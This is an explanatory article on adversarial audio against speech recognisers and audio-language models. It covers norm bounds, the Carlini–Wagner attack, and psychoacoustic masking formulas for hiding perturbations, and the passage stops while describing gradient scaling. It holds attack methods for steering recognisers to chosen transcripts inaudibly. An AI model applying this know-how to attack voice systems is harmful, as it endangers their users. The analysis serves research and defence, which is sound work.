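# Why norm-bounded adversarial audio leaves audible artefacts, and what it costs to remove them

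## Adversarial audio and the norms that bound it

An adversarial audio example is a recording that an attacker has altered so that a machine-learning system produces the wrong output, while a listener should notice little or nothing. For instance, a speech recogniser may transcribe an ordinary sentence as a different one chosen by the attacker. The attacker adds a second signal, the perturbation δ, to the original recording x, so the system receives x + δ.

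Most attacks keep the perturbation δ small by capping its norm, a formula that reduces a whole signal to one number. The norm is easy to compute and the cap is easy to enforce. But the norm measures the values in a file rather than how audible they are, and listeners often hear hiss or distortion in recordings that stay within the cap.

### Sound as a list of numbers

Digital audio stores a sound wave as samples, which are readings taken at regular intervals. Speech systems commonly use 16,000 samples per second, each a 16-bit whole number between −32,768 and 32,767, with silence at zero. A five-second clip is therefore a list of 80,000 numbers, and δ is another list of the same length. Many papers rescale the samples to run from −1 to 1, where a change of 0.001 equals about 33 steps on the 16-bit scale.

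Decibels (dB) express a signal's level relative to a reference, on a logarithmic scale. In this literature the reference is usually the original recording. For amplitudes the formula is 20·log₁₀ of the ratio, so ten times the amplitude is 20 dB more and half the amplitude is about 6 dB less. Power grows with the square of amplitude, so the formula for powers is 10·log₁₀ of the ratio, which gives the same answer.

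A spectrogram rearranges the same information. Software cuts the recording into short overlapping frames and measures how much energy each frame holds in each narrow frequency band. Most speech systems begin with some version of this step. The usual norms apply to the raw samples, without regard to frequency or to what else is sounding at that moment.

### The systems under attack

Speech recognisers turn speech into text, and researchers score them by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Extra words can push the rate above 100%. Speaker recognition systems use the same signal, but *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) explains that they extract features of the speaker's identity, while speech recognisers extract meaning. An attack on a speaker recognition system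 has to change who seems to be talking and can leave the words unchanged.

Speech enhancement systems, which turn noisy speech into cleaner speech, do not reliably remove adversarial perturbations along with the rest of the noise. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) used adversarial noise to make four open-source denoisers output gibberish.

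Audio-language models are large language models that accept sound as well as text. Many rely on a speech tokeniser, which converts the waveform into units that the language model takes as input. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, attacked the tokeniser and tested the results on nine speech recognisers and four audio-language models. As a control, they compared the perturbation with random noise of the same energy. On HuBERT, one of the speech models they used to build the attack, the perturbation produced a word error rate of about 193%, compared with about 10% for the noise. So although δ may sound like noise, its damage comes mostly from its exact shape and only partly from its size.

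### The standard problem

Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, write the usual formulation as

$$\text{minimise}_{\delta}\;\; \ell(f(x+\delta),\,y) + \alpha\,\|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \|\delta\| < \epsilon$$

Here f is the system under attack and y is the output the attacker wants. The loss ℓ measures how far the system's output is from y. The norm bound ε is the largest size δ may have, and α sets how strongly a larger δ is penalised within that limit. An algorithm adjusts δ in small steps that lower the loss, and pulls it back whenever it exceeds the bound. An attacker who will accept any wrong output instead maximises the loss on the correct answer.

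Some versions set α to zero. Nothing in the problem then favours a δ quieter than ε allows, and how the result sounds depends heavily on the attacker's choice of ε and on which norm ε bounds.

The formulation is still in use. In *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*, Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) minimise a loss under an L2 bound. Zhang and colleagues combine an L∞ bound with a penalty on the L2 norm. Both groups also add a masking model, which steers the perturbation to where louder sound may hide it.

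### L2, L∞ and signal-to-noise ratio

Take a toy recording of four samples, x = (1000, −2000, 2000, −4000), and a perturbation δ = (3, −4, 0, 12).

The **L∞ norm**, or max-norm, is the largest absolute value in δ, which is 12 here. An L∞ bound of 12 lets every sample move by up to 12 steps in either direction, and the norm is the same whether one sample moves by 12 steps or all of them do.

The **L2 norm** is the square root of the sum of the squared values, which here is √(9 + 16 + 0 + 144) = 13. It measures total energy, so it grows with duration. Two seconds of steady hiss have an L2 norm about 1.4 times that of one second, while the L∞ norm stays the same.

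The **signal-to-noise ratio** (SNR) compares the power of the original with the power of the perturbation. The L2 norm of x is 5,000, so the SNR is 20·log₁₀(5000/13), or about 52 dB. A higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. At 0 dB the two are equally powerful, and below 0 dB the perturbation is more powerful. When Makarov and colleagues removed all limits on the perturbation, their attack on one enhancement model hit its target almost perfectly, but it had an average SNR of about −3 dB and was clearly audible.

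For a given recording, an L2 bound and a minimum SNR are the same constraint in different units. In the toy example, the SNR is at least 20 dB when the L2 norm of δ is at most 500. *Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (2026) sets its L2 budgets from SNR targets ranging from 0 to 40 dB.

An L∞ bound can also guarantee a minimum SNR. *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defending speech recognisers, requires an SNR of at least 27 dB, which limits the perturbation's power to about 1/500 of the speech's. It divides the recording's average power by about 500 and uses the square root of the result as the L∞ bound. If the typical (root-mean-square) amplitude of the speech is 2,000, no sample may change by more than about 89. A perturbation that is at the bound in every sample gives an SNR of exactly 27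 dB, and any smaller perturbation gives a higher SNR.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack of 2018

Targeted attacks of this kind began with Carlini and Wagner's *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018). Earlier attacks on speech recognisers had mostly produced arbitrary errors or phonetically similar phrases, or had synthesised new sounds from scratch. Carlini and Wagner altered existing recordings so that Mozilla's implementation of DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, transcribed them as any phrase they chose.

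They used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of recorded speech, and gave each clip ten wrong target phrases picked at random. Every attempt produced a transcript that matched its target exactly, which was the criterion for success.

Carlini and Wagner measure distortion as the loudness of the perturbation δ relative to the recording x, or dB(δ) − dB(x), where the dB level of a signal is 20·log₁₀ of its largest sample. The toy perturbation above peaks at 12 and the recording at 4,000, which gives about −50 dB. A more negative value means a quieter perturbation. The measure is in effect the L∞ norm of δ relative to the peak of the recording. Carlini and Wagner note that most research on adversarial images had settled on Lp norms, most often L∞, and they follow that convention.

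| What the recogniser had to output | Reported distortion | Peak of δ as a share of the peak of x |
|---|---|---|
| A chosen phrase, first version of the attack | −31 dB (mean) | 2.8% |
| A chosen phrase, improved loss function | −38 dB (mean) | 1.3% |
| Text at 50 characters per second, the maximum | −18 dB (mean) | 13% |
| A chosen phrase, starting from classical music | −20 dB (mean) | 10% |
| Nothing at all | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

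Perturbation levels varied widely around the averages. In the first version, the 95% interval ran from −15 to −45 dB, so for some clips the perturbation peaked at nearly a fifth of the level of the speech. Clips made with the improved loss worked reliably only when DeepSpeech used the simpler of its two methods for producing text.

Carlini and Wagner called the perturbation "nearly inaudible" and likened its level of −31 dB to the difference in loudness between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They acknowledged that the measure might be imperfect, but held that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible. As evidence, they showed a plot of two overlaid waveforms and posted samples online for readers to judge. A year later, Qin and colleagues, including Carlini, wrote that people can hear these perturbations.

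The reported numbers probably looked more reassuring than they were, for two reasons. The abstract describes the altered audio as over 99.9% similar to the original. That fits −31 dB in terms of power, where the perturbation is 0.08% of the original, but in amplitude it is 2.8%. The −31 dB figure also compares peaks, so it does not mean an SNR of 31 dB. Speech is usually far below its brief peaks, while steady noise stays close to its own. If speech peaks at 20,000 and has a typical amplitude of 2,000, a perturbation at −31 dB can reach about 560, and staying at that level throughout would give an SNR of only 11 dB. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations would have had a higher SNR than that, because their method also reduced total energy, but neither figure can be calculated from the other alone.

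### What the attacker knows, wants and controls

Carlini and Wagner worked in a white-box setting, with access to the model and all its parameters, so they could compute exactly how each sample affected the output. In a black-box setting, the attacker can at most submit audio and observe the output. A common workaround is transfer, in which the attacker builds δ on a model they can inspect and then applies it to the target. Nafez and colleagues built δ on public recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, and applied it to privately adapted versions of them. The attack raised the adapted models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6% without querying them.

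That attack was untargeted, meaning that any error would do, whereas a targeted attack must produce one output chosen in advance. Carlini and Wagner thought untargeted attacks on recognisers mostly uninteresting, since getting "sentense" for "sentence" helps nobody. That view is now dated, because an untargeted attack that raises word error rates above 90% leaves almost nothing of the transcript. The two goals still seem to require different δ. In the table above, erasing speech took far less distortion than replacing it with a chosen phrase.

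A digital attack feeds the altered file straight to the system. An over-the-air attack plays the file through a loudspeaker, and the room and microphone change both x and δ before they reach the system. Carlini and Wagner's examples did not work over the air. Qin and colleagues' examples worked in simulated rooms but only partly in real ones. Surveys still use this distinction. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), for example, divides attacks on hearing systems by white-box or black-box access and by digital or physical delivery.

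### Imperceptible or merely natural

Papers in this field use "imperceptible", "unnoticeable" and "high quality" loosely, and the words cover at least two separate claims.

A perturbation δ is imperceptible if people cannot tell x + δ from x when comparing them, and Qin and colleagues define it the same way. An ABX test checks this. The listener hears the original and the altered version, then one of them again without a label, and has to say which it was. If listeners do no better than guessing, the perturbation meets the definition.

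An altered recording is natural if it passes for an ordinary recording when heard alone. This is a weaker standard, but often the more relevant one, since the victim of an attack rarely has the original for comparison. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) tested something close to it. For each clip, 25 people heard the altered audio three times and said whether they had noticed anything abnormal. They also said whether they could make out any words, which is an even weaker test because a clip can be obviously noisy and still hide its target phrase.

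Naturalness depends on what people expect recordings to sound like. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked listeners whether each clip was clean and whether it was identical to the original, and they rated even the untouched originals clean only 82% of the time. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) objects to the labels "noisy" and "clean" because white noise occurs in plenty of recordings that haven't been attacked. If the originals are noisy, comparing them with the adversarial clips makes the attack seem better than it is.

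The same perturbation can meet one standard and fail the other. Nafez and colleagues describe their 27 dB perturbations as nearly imperceptible, but also as a steady background hiss that may be faintly audible in the pauses between words. A listener comparing the altered clip with the original could well notice the hiss, while someone who heard only the altered clip might attribute it to a cheap microphone.

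A norm bound is meant to meet the stricter standard by keeping x + δ numerically close to x. An attacker who only needs the audio to sound natural can do without one. The attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) alters a model's internal representation of the speech, then uses a vocoder, a program that generates audio from such representations, to rebuild the recording. It adds no explicit noise signal to the waveform, so there is no δ to bound.

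## Why a small norm can still be audible

Whether anyone hears the perturbation δ depends less on its norm than on where its energy falls in time and frequency, and on what the recording contains there. The L2 and L∞ norms don't capture either of these. Randomly reordering a perturbation's samples leaves both norms unchanged but can turn a low hum into a hiss.

### Pauses get the same allowance as speech

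An L∞ bound allows a sample in the silence between two words to change by as much as a sample in the middle of a loud vowel. Qin and colleagues describe the result, in Carlini and Wagner's attack, as a small perturbation added consistently throughout the clip. But the level of speech changes by tens of decibels within a second, and speech masks less of the perturbation when it is quieter.

Suppose that a recording of speech peaks at 10,000 on the 16-bit scale and the attacker sets ε = 100. Relative to the peak, the perturbation is at

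$$20\log_{10}\frac{100}{10{,}000} = -40\ \text{dB}$$

which is slightly quieter than the average for Carlini and Wagner's improved attack. In a pause, only room noise remains, with an amplitude of perhaps 10. Relative to that noise, a perturbation that stays at the bound is at

$$20\log_{10}\frac{100}{10} = +20\ \text{dB}$$

The perturbation has ten times the amplitude of the room noise, so a listener who would never notice it under the speech may hear it whenever the speaker pauses.

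An SNR averaged over the whole clip hides how low the SNR falls during pauses. If the clip consists of four seconds of speech with a typical amplitude of 2,000 and one second of pause, its overall SNR is about 25 dB, but the SNR is 26 dB during the speech and −20 dB during the pause. The pause barely affects the average because it contributes almost nothing to the recording's power.

Audibility also depends on playback volume, which a norm calculated from the file cannot reflect. At a low volume, the room noise and the perturbation may both be too faint to hear, while headphones turned up high can expose a perturbation that went unnoticed on a laptop speaker.

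An attacker could leave the pauses alone, but an L∞ bound gives them no reason to. Once the change to one sample has reached ε, changing the others by the same amount doesn't increase the norm. Carlini and Wagner added a penalty on total energy, partly because minimising the L∞ norm directly tended to oscillate without settling on a solution. The penalty discourages changes that don't help the attack, but changes in a pause often do help. DeepSpeech divides audio into 50 frames per second and estimates the probability of every character in each frame, including the silent ones. If the attacker's phrase is longer than the spoken one, some of its letters may have to go in frames where nobody is speaking.

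A universal perturbation is a single fixed signal that an attacker can add to any recording. It cannot avoid the pauses, because they fall at different moments in each recording. In *WaveGuard*, a study of defences for speech recognisers, Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) built a universal perturbation with an L∞ bound of 400. In the example above, a perturbation at that bound would be 32 dB above the room noise.

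### The same energy can be a hiss or a click

Consider two perturbations at 16,000 samples per second. One alternates irregularly between +100 and −100 for a full second. The other does the same between +1,000 and −1,000, but only for 160 samples, or a hundredth of a second. Their L2 norms are

$$100\sqrt{16{,}000} \approx 12{,}650 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1{,}000\sqrt{160} \approx 12{,}650$$

An L2 bound treats two perturbations with the same total energy as equal, even if one is spread over time and the other is concentrated in a short burst. A minimum SNR does the same for any given recording. In a quiet passage, the long perturbation sounds like a steady hiss and the short one like a sharp click. If the click coincides with a loud "s", the speech may hide it completely. Speech can't hide the hiss in this way, because the hiss lasts longer than most words and continues into the pauses around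 them.

An L∞ bound of 100 allows the hiss and rules out the burst wherever they occur. This is sometimes wrong, because nobody would have heard the burst in the middle of the "s".

### Hearing is more sensitive at some frequencies

Two pure tones of equal amplitude and duration, one at 100 Hz and one at 3,000 Hz, have practically identical norms, but people hear the 3,000 Hz tone more easily. Near the threshold of hearing, the 100 Hz tone has to be roughly 30 dB stronger, or about 30 times the amplitude, before a listener with normal hearing notices it. The gap narrows for louder sounds, but an attacker who wants δ to go unnoticed is working with faint ones.

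In *Beyond L_p clipping*, Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues (2021) make two main objections to norm bounds in audio. One, for which they cite the international standard on equal loudness, is that an attacker can change low frequencies more than high ones before the change becomes noticeable. Their example, which contrasts 100–200 Hz with 10,000–20,000 Hz, is a poor one. Hearing is most sensitive at about 2,000 to 5,000 Hz and gets worse again above that, and many adults hear little or nothing near 20,000 Hz. A recording with 16,000 samples per second also cannot contain anything above 8,000 Hz. The general objection still holds, because a waveform norm counts energy equally at every frequency.

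Noise spread evenly from 0 to 8,000 Hz has three eighths of its energy in the range where hearing is most sensitive. Moving δ to lower frequencies would make it harder to hear, but may also make the attack less effective. Much of the information that distinguishes consonants lies above 2,000 Hz, so a recogniser probably relies on some of the frequencies that people hear best.

### How the optimiser fills the allowance

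The bound sets only the maximum change to each sample. The actual change depends on the optimiser. Many attacks use sign-gradient steps. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss would rise for each sample as that sample increases. A sign step keeps only the sign of each rate and moves every sample by the same amount.

Suppose the gradient for four samples is (0.9, −0.0001, 0.02, −0.5). The second sample has almost no influence on the recogniser. An ordinary gradient step, scaled so that the largest change is 10, would alter the samples by about (−10, 0, −0.2, 5.6). A sign step of 10 would alter them by (−10, 10, −10, 10), changing the second sample as much as the first, which has the most influence.

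Qin and colleagues use steps of this kind in the first stage of their attack. After each step, they clip δ by resetting any sample beyond the bound to +ε or −ε. A sample that keeps moving in the same direction soon reaches the bound and stays there. When most samples are at the bound, δ has nearly as much energy as the bound allows. If the signs also follow little pattern from one sample to the next, that energy spreads across the whole spectrum, and people hear it as hiss.

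An L∞ bound encourages perturbations that spread across the whole clip. It lets every sample move by the same amount, and the change that lowers the loss fastest, at least over a small step, is a sign step, which moves every sample by that full amount. Under an L2 bound, the fastest change is proportional to the gradient, so the perturbation is concentrated on the samples that most affect the loss. Some optimisers reduce this difference. Adam, which Carlini and Wagner used, scales each sample's step by the recent gradients for that sample, so its early steps also tend to be similar in size throughout the clip.

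The other main objection in Abdullah and colleagues' paper is to clipping. Hard clipping is the harsh distortion heard from an overloaded amplifier. It flattens the tops of the waves, which adds new frequencies. A 1,000 Hz tone clipped very hard approaches a square wave, with added tones at 3,000, 5,000 and 7,000 Hz. The 3,000 Hz tone has a third of the original tone's amplitude and falls where hearing is most sensitive.

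The paper's comparison probably overstates the harm because its example clips a whole signal, whereas a norm-bounded attack clips only δ and leaves the speech intact. If δ is already close to noise, clipping it mostly produces slightly different noise. Harmonics are a more serious risk when δ contains something like a steady tone.

Abdullah and colleagues' own attack suggests that sign steps alone don't ruin the sound. It also starts each iteration with a sign step, but then rescales the result at each frequency to the masking threshold, the level below which the speech should hide it. They asked 100 people to compare six pairs of recordings, each with one from their attack and one from Carlini and Wagner's. Depending on the pair, 83% to 97% judged Carlini and Wagner's recording noisier, and most of those people found the noise at least slightly annoying. The study compared two complete attacks,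 so it can't show how much of the improvement came from avoiding clipping and how much from accounting for human hearing.

The loss function can also add unnecessary noise. Carlini and Wagner's first version used the loss with which DeepSpeech was trained. In their example, the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX". Only the last letter needs to change, but this loss still rewards making the "A" more like an "A". Their improved loss stops rewarding a character once it is the most probable one. It also gives each character its own weight, so that a difficult letter does not force a stronger perturbation on the easy ones. These changes reduced average distortion by 7 dB, so some of the noise in the first version was unnecessary, at least against the simpler of DeepSpeech's two decoding methods.

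### Models respond to detail that people ignore

This matters mainly because recognisers can respond to detail that people cannot hear. Training rewards correct transcripts of ordinary recordings and does not normally penalise reliance on such detail. If recognisers responded only to what people hear, an attacker would have to make audible changes, and a perturbation that sounded like faint hiss would do no more harm than ordinary hiss.

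Tiny changes can have a large effect when they add up across many samples. Suppose, as a simplification, that a recogniser chooses between two letters by multiplying each of a clip's n samples by a weight of size w and adding the results. If the attacker moves every sample by ε in whichever direction helps, the total shifts by nεw. If the directions are random, most of the shifts cancel and the total typically moves by about √n·εw. For one second of audio, with 16,000 samples, choosing the directions shifts the total about 126 times as far as random changes typically would.

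The two versions can sound like much the same hiss to a listener, because hearing depends largely on how much energy arrives in each frequency band over a short time, and hardly at all on whether a particular sample went up or down. Real recognisers are far more complicated than a weighted sum, but the calculation fits the control experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which random noise with the same energy as the perturbation did little damage.

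Hussain and colleagues provide more direct evidence, though it is still circumstantial. Their defence transcribes a clip, transforms the audio, transcribes it again and raises an alarm if the two transcripts differ too much. Two of the transformations keep mainly the information that matters for hearing speech:

- A mel spectrogram groups frequencies into bands spaced roughly as the ear separates them, and discards phase, the exact position of each wave within its cycle. The software then estimates the missing information and rebuilds the sound.
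- Linear predictive coding describes each short stretch of speech as a source of sound passing through a filter that stands for the vocal tract. The software keeps the filter and replaces the source with random noise.

In one example, the recogniser transcribed a clip made with Qin and colleagues' attack as "hey google". After either transformation, it transcribed the clip as "this is no place for you", which is what the speaker had said.

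That alone does not prove that the attack relied on inaudible detail, because cruder changes, such as rounding each sample to 6 bits, also restored the sentence. The perturbation may simply have been fragile. Attacks designed with the defence in mind provide stronger evidence. Hussain and colleagues optimised δ to fool the recogniser and also survive the mel spectrogram, a representation closer to human hearing, but they could not easily do so without clearly audible noise.

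### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Norm bounds had seemed to work well on images. Qin and colleagues note that changes too small to alter a picture's 8-bit brightness values can be enough to fool an image classifier. Nobody could see a change that small, so it hardly mattered that the norm was a crude model of vision.

Audio attacks have needed much larger changes relative to what people can detect. Carlini and Wagner's improved attack averages −38 dB, which allows samples in a recording that peaks at 10,000 to move by about 126 steps on the 16-bit scale. At that size, whether people hear the perturbation depends on where it is placed.

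Norms don't reliably measure how noticeable noise is in pictures either. The same noise is easier to see against a clear sky than on gravel, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge some debate about norms among image researchers. Speech is a harder case because the loud sounds that mask noise keep giving way to pauses that expose it. In the earlier example, the peak of the speech is 1,000 times the amplitude of the pause, and a listener hears both within moments of each other.

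An attack on an image classifier also usually has to change only one label, whereas a targeted attack on a speech recogniser may have to control a whole sentence. Audio tasks that resemble classification are closer to the image case. Schwarzer and colleagues cite user studies in which perturbations limited only by a norm appeared imperceptible, both in attacks on speaker verification and in weaker attacks on speech recognisers, such as untargeted or single-word ones. These results suggest that the difference between sound and images is only part of the explanation, and that a norm bound can be enough to keep a perturbation inaudible when the attack needs only a very small one.

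### Does norm-bounded noise inevitably leave traces?

In the abstract of *SMACK*, Yu, Chang and colleagues make the stronger claim that noise added under norm bounds "inevitably" leaves unnatural traces, which people can recognise and defences can use. The introduction says "often inevitably". Their own attack changes the prosody of speech, and most of the 168 people in their listening study found its results more natural than those of two norm-bounded attacks. A comparison with two attacks supports at most the introduction's weaker wording.

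Norm-bounded adversarial audio does not always leave audible artefacts. A norm bound sets only a maximum, so it allows any smaller perturbation, including none. With ε = 100, it allows changes of a single step per sample, which are 80 dB below a peak of 10,000 and would rarely be audible. It also allows any perturbation carefully hidden beneath the speech, provided that its peaks stay within 100. The attacks by Makarov, Zhang and their respective colleagues keep a norm bound and add a masking model. Every perturbation has a largest sample and is therefore norm-bounded for some value of ε, so being norm-bounded does not determine how an attack sounds.

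An attacker can insert a full sentence of their choice without adding obvious noise, at least on Lingvo, the recogniser that Qin and colleagues attacked. The first stage of their attack uses sign steps and an L∞ bound. They then drop the bound and penalise whatever rises above the masking threshold. The finished attack still produced every target sentence. People who heard single clips reported background noise in 23% of cases, compared with 66% for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 19% for untouched recordings.

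This does not show whether the original norm ball contained such a quiet solution, because the second stage could raise individual samples above ε. They also found the masking penalty hard to minimise unless δ started fairly small, so the norm bound in the first stage was useful for providing that starting point.

Schwarzer and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the constraint. They attacked one speech denoiser, Demucs, with one reverberant and slightly noisy clip, using the same optimiser and starting point each time. In two runs they limited the L∞ or L2 norm of δ's spectrogram instead of its samples, and in another they used their own masking limit. They set the norm limits so that each attack damaged the output's intelligibility at least about as much as the masked one did. The norm-limited perturbations were more audible, with energy at frequencies and moments where people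 notice it.

Because the task and the optimiser were held constant, the difference should come from the constraint. However, the evidence is thin, because the researchers relied on a single clip and their own listening, though they posted samples online for others to judge. A masking limit did not guarantee good sound either, since one set 12 dB looser than the researchers' own produced the most audible artefacts and allowed the strongest attack.

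A norm bound does not force an attack to be audible, but it also does not steer the optimiser towards inaudible perturbations over audible ones of the same size. This may not matter if the task needs only a tiny perturbation. An attack constrained only by a norm bound will usually leave some hiss or distortion when its target is a long chosen sentence.

Software can detect an attack that people cannot hear. When the attacker had not planned for the defence, Hussain and colleagues' transformations identified Carlini and Wagner's attack with 98.5% to 100% accuracy. They identified Qin and colleagues' attack, which uses masking to hide the noise from listeners, with 99% to 100% accuracy, and the masked clips were, if anything, easier to tell apart from ordinary recordings.

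## How psychoacoustic masking hides a perturbation

Unlike a norm bound, which sets one limit on δ for the whole recording, a masking threshold sets a separate limit for each frequency at each moment. That limit is higher during a loud vowel than in a pause.

MP3 encoders use masking thresholds to decide which details of a recording they can store roughly or leave out. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) uses the same thresholds to add sound where an encoder could remove it. Later attacks of this type calculate the threshold in much the same way and differ mainly in how they keep δ below it.

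### Masking in frequency and in time

In simultaneous masking, a loud sound (the masker) makes a quieter one inaudible while both are playing. The inner ear separates frequencies only roughly, so a loud tone at 1,000 Hz also stimulates the parts of the ear that respond to nearby frequencies. A faint tone at 990 Hz then adds too little stimulation for a listener to notice. The masker's stimulation spreads further towards higher frequencies than towards lower ones, and the imbalance grows as the masker gets louder. A loud sound can therefore hide a fairly wide range of frequencies above its own but few below.

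Masking also extends across time. Listeners can miss faint sounds for about a tenth of a second after a loud sound stops, which is called post-masking. Pre-masking is much shorter and hides faint sounds that come just before a loud one. It happens because perception takes time, so a loud sound can overtake a faint one that arrived a few milliseconds earlier.

Qin and colleagues model only simultaneous masking. Schwarzer and colleagues add post-masking and pre-masking by carrying each threshold over to later and earlier frames. For later frames, they multiply the threshold by e^(−0.02t) after t milliseconds and set it to zero at 100 ms. If this applies to the threshold in decibels, as the cut-off at zero suggests, a threshold of 60 dB falls to about 40 dB after 20 ms and 22 dB after 50 ms. For earlier frames, the decay is eight times as fast and the cut-off is at 20 ms. Their frames start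 16 ms apart, so pre-masking reaches only one frame back, where a threshold of 60 dB falls to about 5 dB. If several thresholds apply to the same point, they use the highest.

Temporal masking lets an attacker make the perturbation somewhat louder while keeping it masked. When Schwarzer and colleagues removed temporal masking in a test on one clip, they had to raise the remaining threshold by 3.6 dB to make the attack as strong as before.

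### The threshold in quiet and the Bark scale

Even in silence, a sound has to reach a certain level before anyone can hear it. This level is the threshold in quiet. It uses a different decibel scale from the one used so far, because the reference is a fixed sound pressure close to the faintest that people can hear, and no longer the recording. On this scale, ordinary conversation is at about 60 dB. If f is the frequency in kilohertz (thousands of hertz), Qin and colleagues approximate the threshold in quiet as

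$$A(f) = 3.64\,f^{-0.8} - 6.5\,e^{-0.6(f-3.3)^2} + 0.001\,f^4$$

The first term raises the hearing threshold at low frequencies, the second lowers it around 3,300 Hz, where hearing is most sensitive, and the third raises it again at high frequencies. The formula gives a threshold of about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 5 dB at 8,000 Hz.

Masking depends on how far apart two sounds are for the ear, and hertz are a poor measure of that. A gap of 100 Hz is large between two low notes and negligible between two very high ones. The Bark scale corrects for this by dividing the range from 20 Hz to 16,000 Hz into 24 bands, each one Bark wide. With f again in kilohertz, the conversion is

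$$b(f) = 13\arctan(0.76f) + 3.5\arctan\left(\left(\frac{f}{7.5}\right)^2\right)$$

One Bark covers about 100 Hz at the lowest frequencies, 160 Hz around 1,000 Hz and almost 900 Hz around 5,000 Hz. On the Bark scale, a tone's masking pattern has a similar shape at any frequency, so one formula can be used for all frequencies.

### Calculating the threshold

The calculation begins with a short-time Fourier transform, which produces the spectrogram. Qin and colleagues use frames of 2,048 samples and start a new one every 512 samples. Their recordings have 16,000 samples per second, so each frame lasts 128 ms and a new one starts every 32 ms. The transform divides each frame into 1,025 frequency bands, or bins, about 8 Hz apart.

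The next step turns the values into decibels. If s(k) is the transform's output for bin k and N is the frame length, the power in that bin is

$$p(k) = 10\log_{10}\left|\frac{s(k)}{N}\right|^2$$

A file does not determine how loudly someone will play it, so Qin and colleagues set the recording's strongest bin to 96 dB and shift the rest by the same amount:

$$\bar{p}_x(k) = 96 - \max_k p_x(k) + p_x(k)$$

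If the recording's strongest bin has a power of −20 dB and another has −36 dB, adding 116 dB raises them to 96 dB and 80 dB. The perturbation gets the same 116 dB shift. If it were shifted separately so that its own strongest bin reached 96 dB, every perturbation would look equally loud.

The software then picks out as maskers the bins that are at least as strong as the bins on either side, reach the threshold in quiet and are the strongest within half a Bark. It estimates each masker's full level by adding the power of the two adjacent bins to its own.

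Maskers can be tonal, such as the harmonics of a vowel, or noise-like, such as an "s". Noise-like maskers hide other sounds better. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as tonal, which gives a lower and therefore safer threshold. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* distinguishes the two types, as the MPEG audio standard does. With the standard's constants, the threshold for a noise-like masker at 1,000 Hz is about 5 dB higher than for a tonal one of the same level.

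Each masker i contributes a threshold T at every other bin j:

$$T(i,j) = \bar{p}(i) - 6.025 - 0.275\,b(i) + S(i,j)$$

The constants put the threshold some way below the masker even at the masker's own frequency. S is the spreading function, which lowers the threshold further as the distance Δb = b(j) − b(i) grows. It has one slope for each side:

$$S = \begin{cases} 27\,\Delta b & \text{below the masker} \\ \left(-27 + 0.37\max(\bar{p}(i)-40,\,0)\right)\Delta b & \text{above the masker} \end{cases}$$

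For maskers up to 40 dB, the masking threshold falls by 27 dB per Bark on both sides of the masker's frequency. For louder maskers, it falls more gradually above that frequency but still by 27 dB per Bark below it.

Finally, the software combines the contributions of all the maskers with the threshold in quiet. It converts them from decibels to power, adds them and converts the sum back:

$$\theta(j) = 10\log_{10}\left(10^{A(j)/10} + \sum_i 10^{T(i,j)/10}\right)$$

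Two maskers that each contribute 50 dB at some frequency give a threshold of 53 dB there. If one contributes 50 dB and the other 30 dB, the weaker one makes almost no difference. The resulting global masking threshold, θ, has one value for every bin in every frame. It depends only on the original recording, so the attacker needs to calculate it only once.

### One masker at 1,000 Hz

Take a frame with a single masker at 1,000 Hz and 80 dB. Its position on the Bark scale is 8.51, so the threshold at its own frequency is

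$$80 - 6.025 - 0.275 \times 8.51 \approx 71.6\ \text{dB}$$

One Bark below the masker, the threshold is 27 dB lower than at the masker's own frequency. Above the masker, the slope is −27 + 0.37 × 40 = −12.2 dB per Bark, so the threshold one Bark above is only 12.2 dB lower. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a 60 dB masker.

| Position of the added sound | Threshold with an 80 dB masker | Threshold with a 60 dB masker |
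|---|---|---|
| One Bark below (about 850 Hz) | 44.6 dB | 24.6 dB |
| At the masker (1,000 Hz) | 71.6 dB | 51.6 dB |
| One Bark above (about 1,170 Hz) | 59.4 dB | 32.0 dB |

The threshold in quiet is below 5 dB at all three frequencies, so it has no noticeable effect on these values, but it dominates at lower frequencies. Three Bark below the masker, at about 590 Hz, the masker's contribution has fallen to −9 dB, while the threshold in quiet is about 5 dB.

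According to the model, a sound added at 1,000 Hz can reach 38% of the masker's amplitude before anyone hears it. The limit is about 9% one Bark above that frequency and less than 2% one Bark below. The 38% limit may not hold if the added sound is a steady tone at exactly the masker's frequency and in step with it, because the two then merge into one louder tone. Adding 38% to the amplitude raises the level by 2.8 dB, and most people notice a change of about 1 dB in a steady tone. The listener might therefore hear that the original had changed, though they wouldn't hear a separate sound.

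### Scaling the gradient

Schönherr and colleagues attacked Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that combines a neural network with an older statistical model of speech. Kaldi first computes a spectrogram, and they made this step part of the network so that the gradient could pass back through it to the individual audio samples. In each spectrogram bin, the attack multiplies the gradient by factors between 0 and 1 that depend on how far the perturbation is below the masking threshold.

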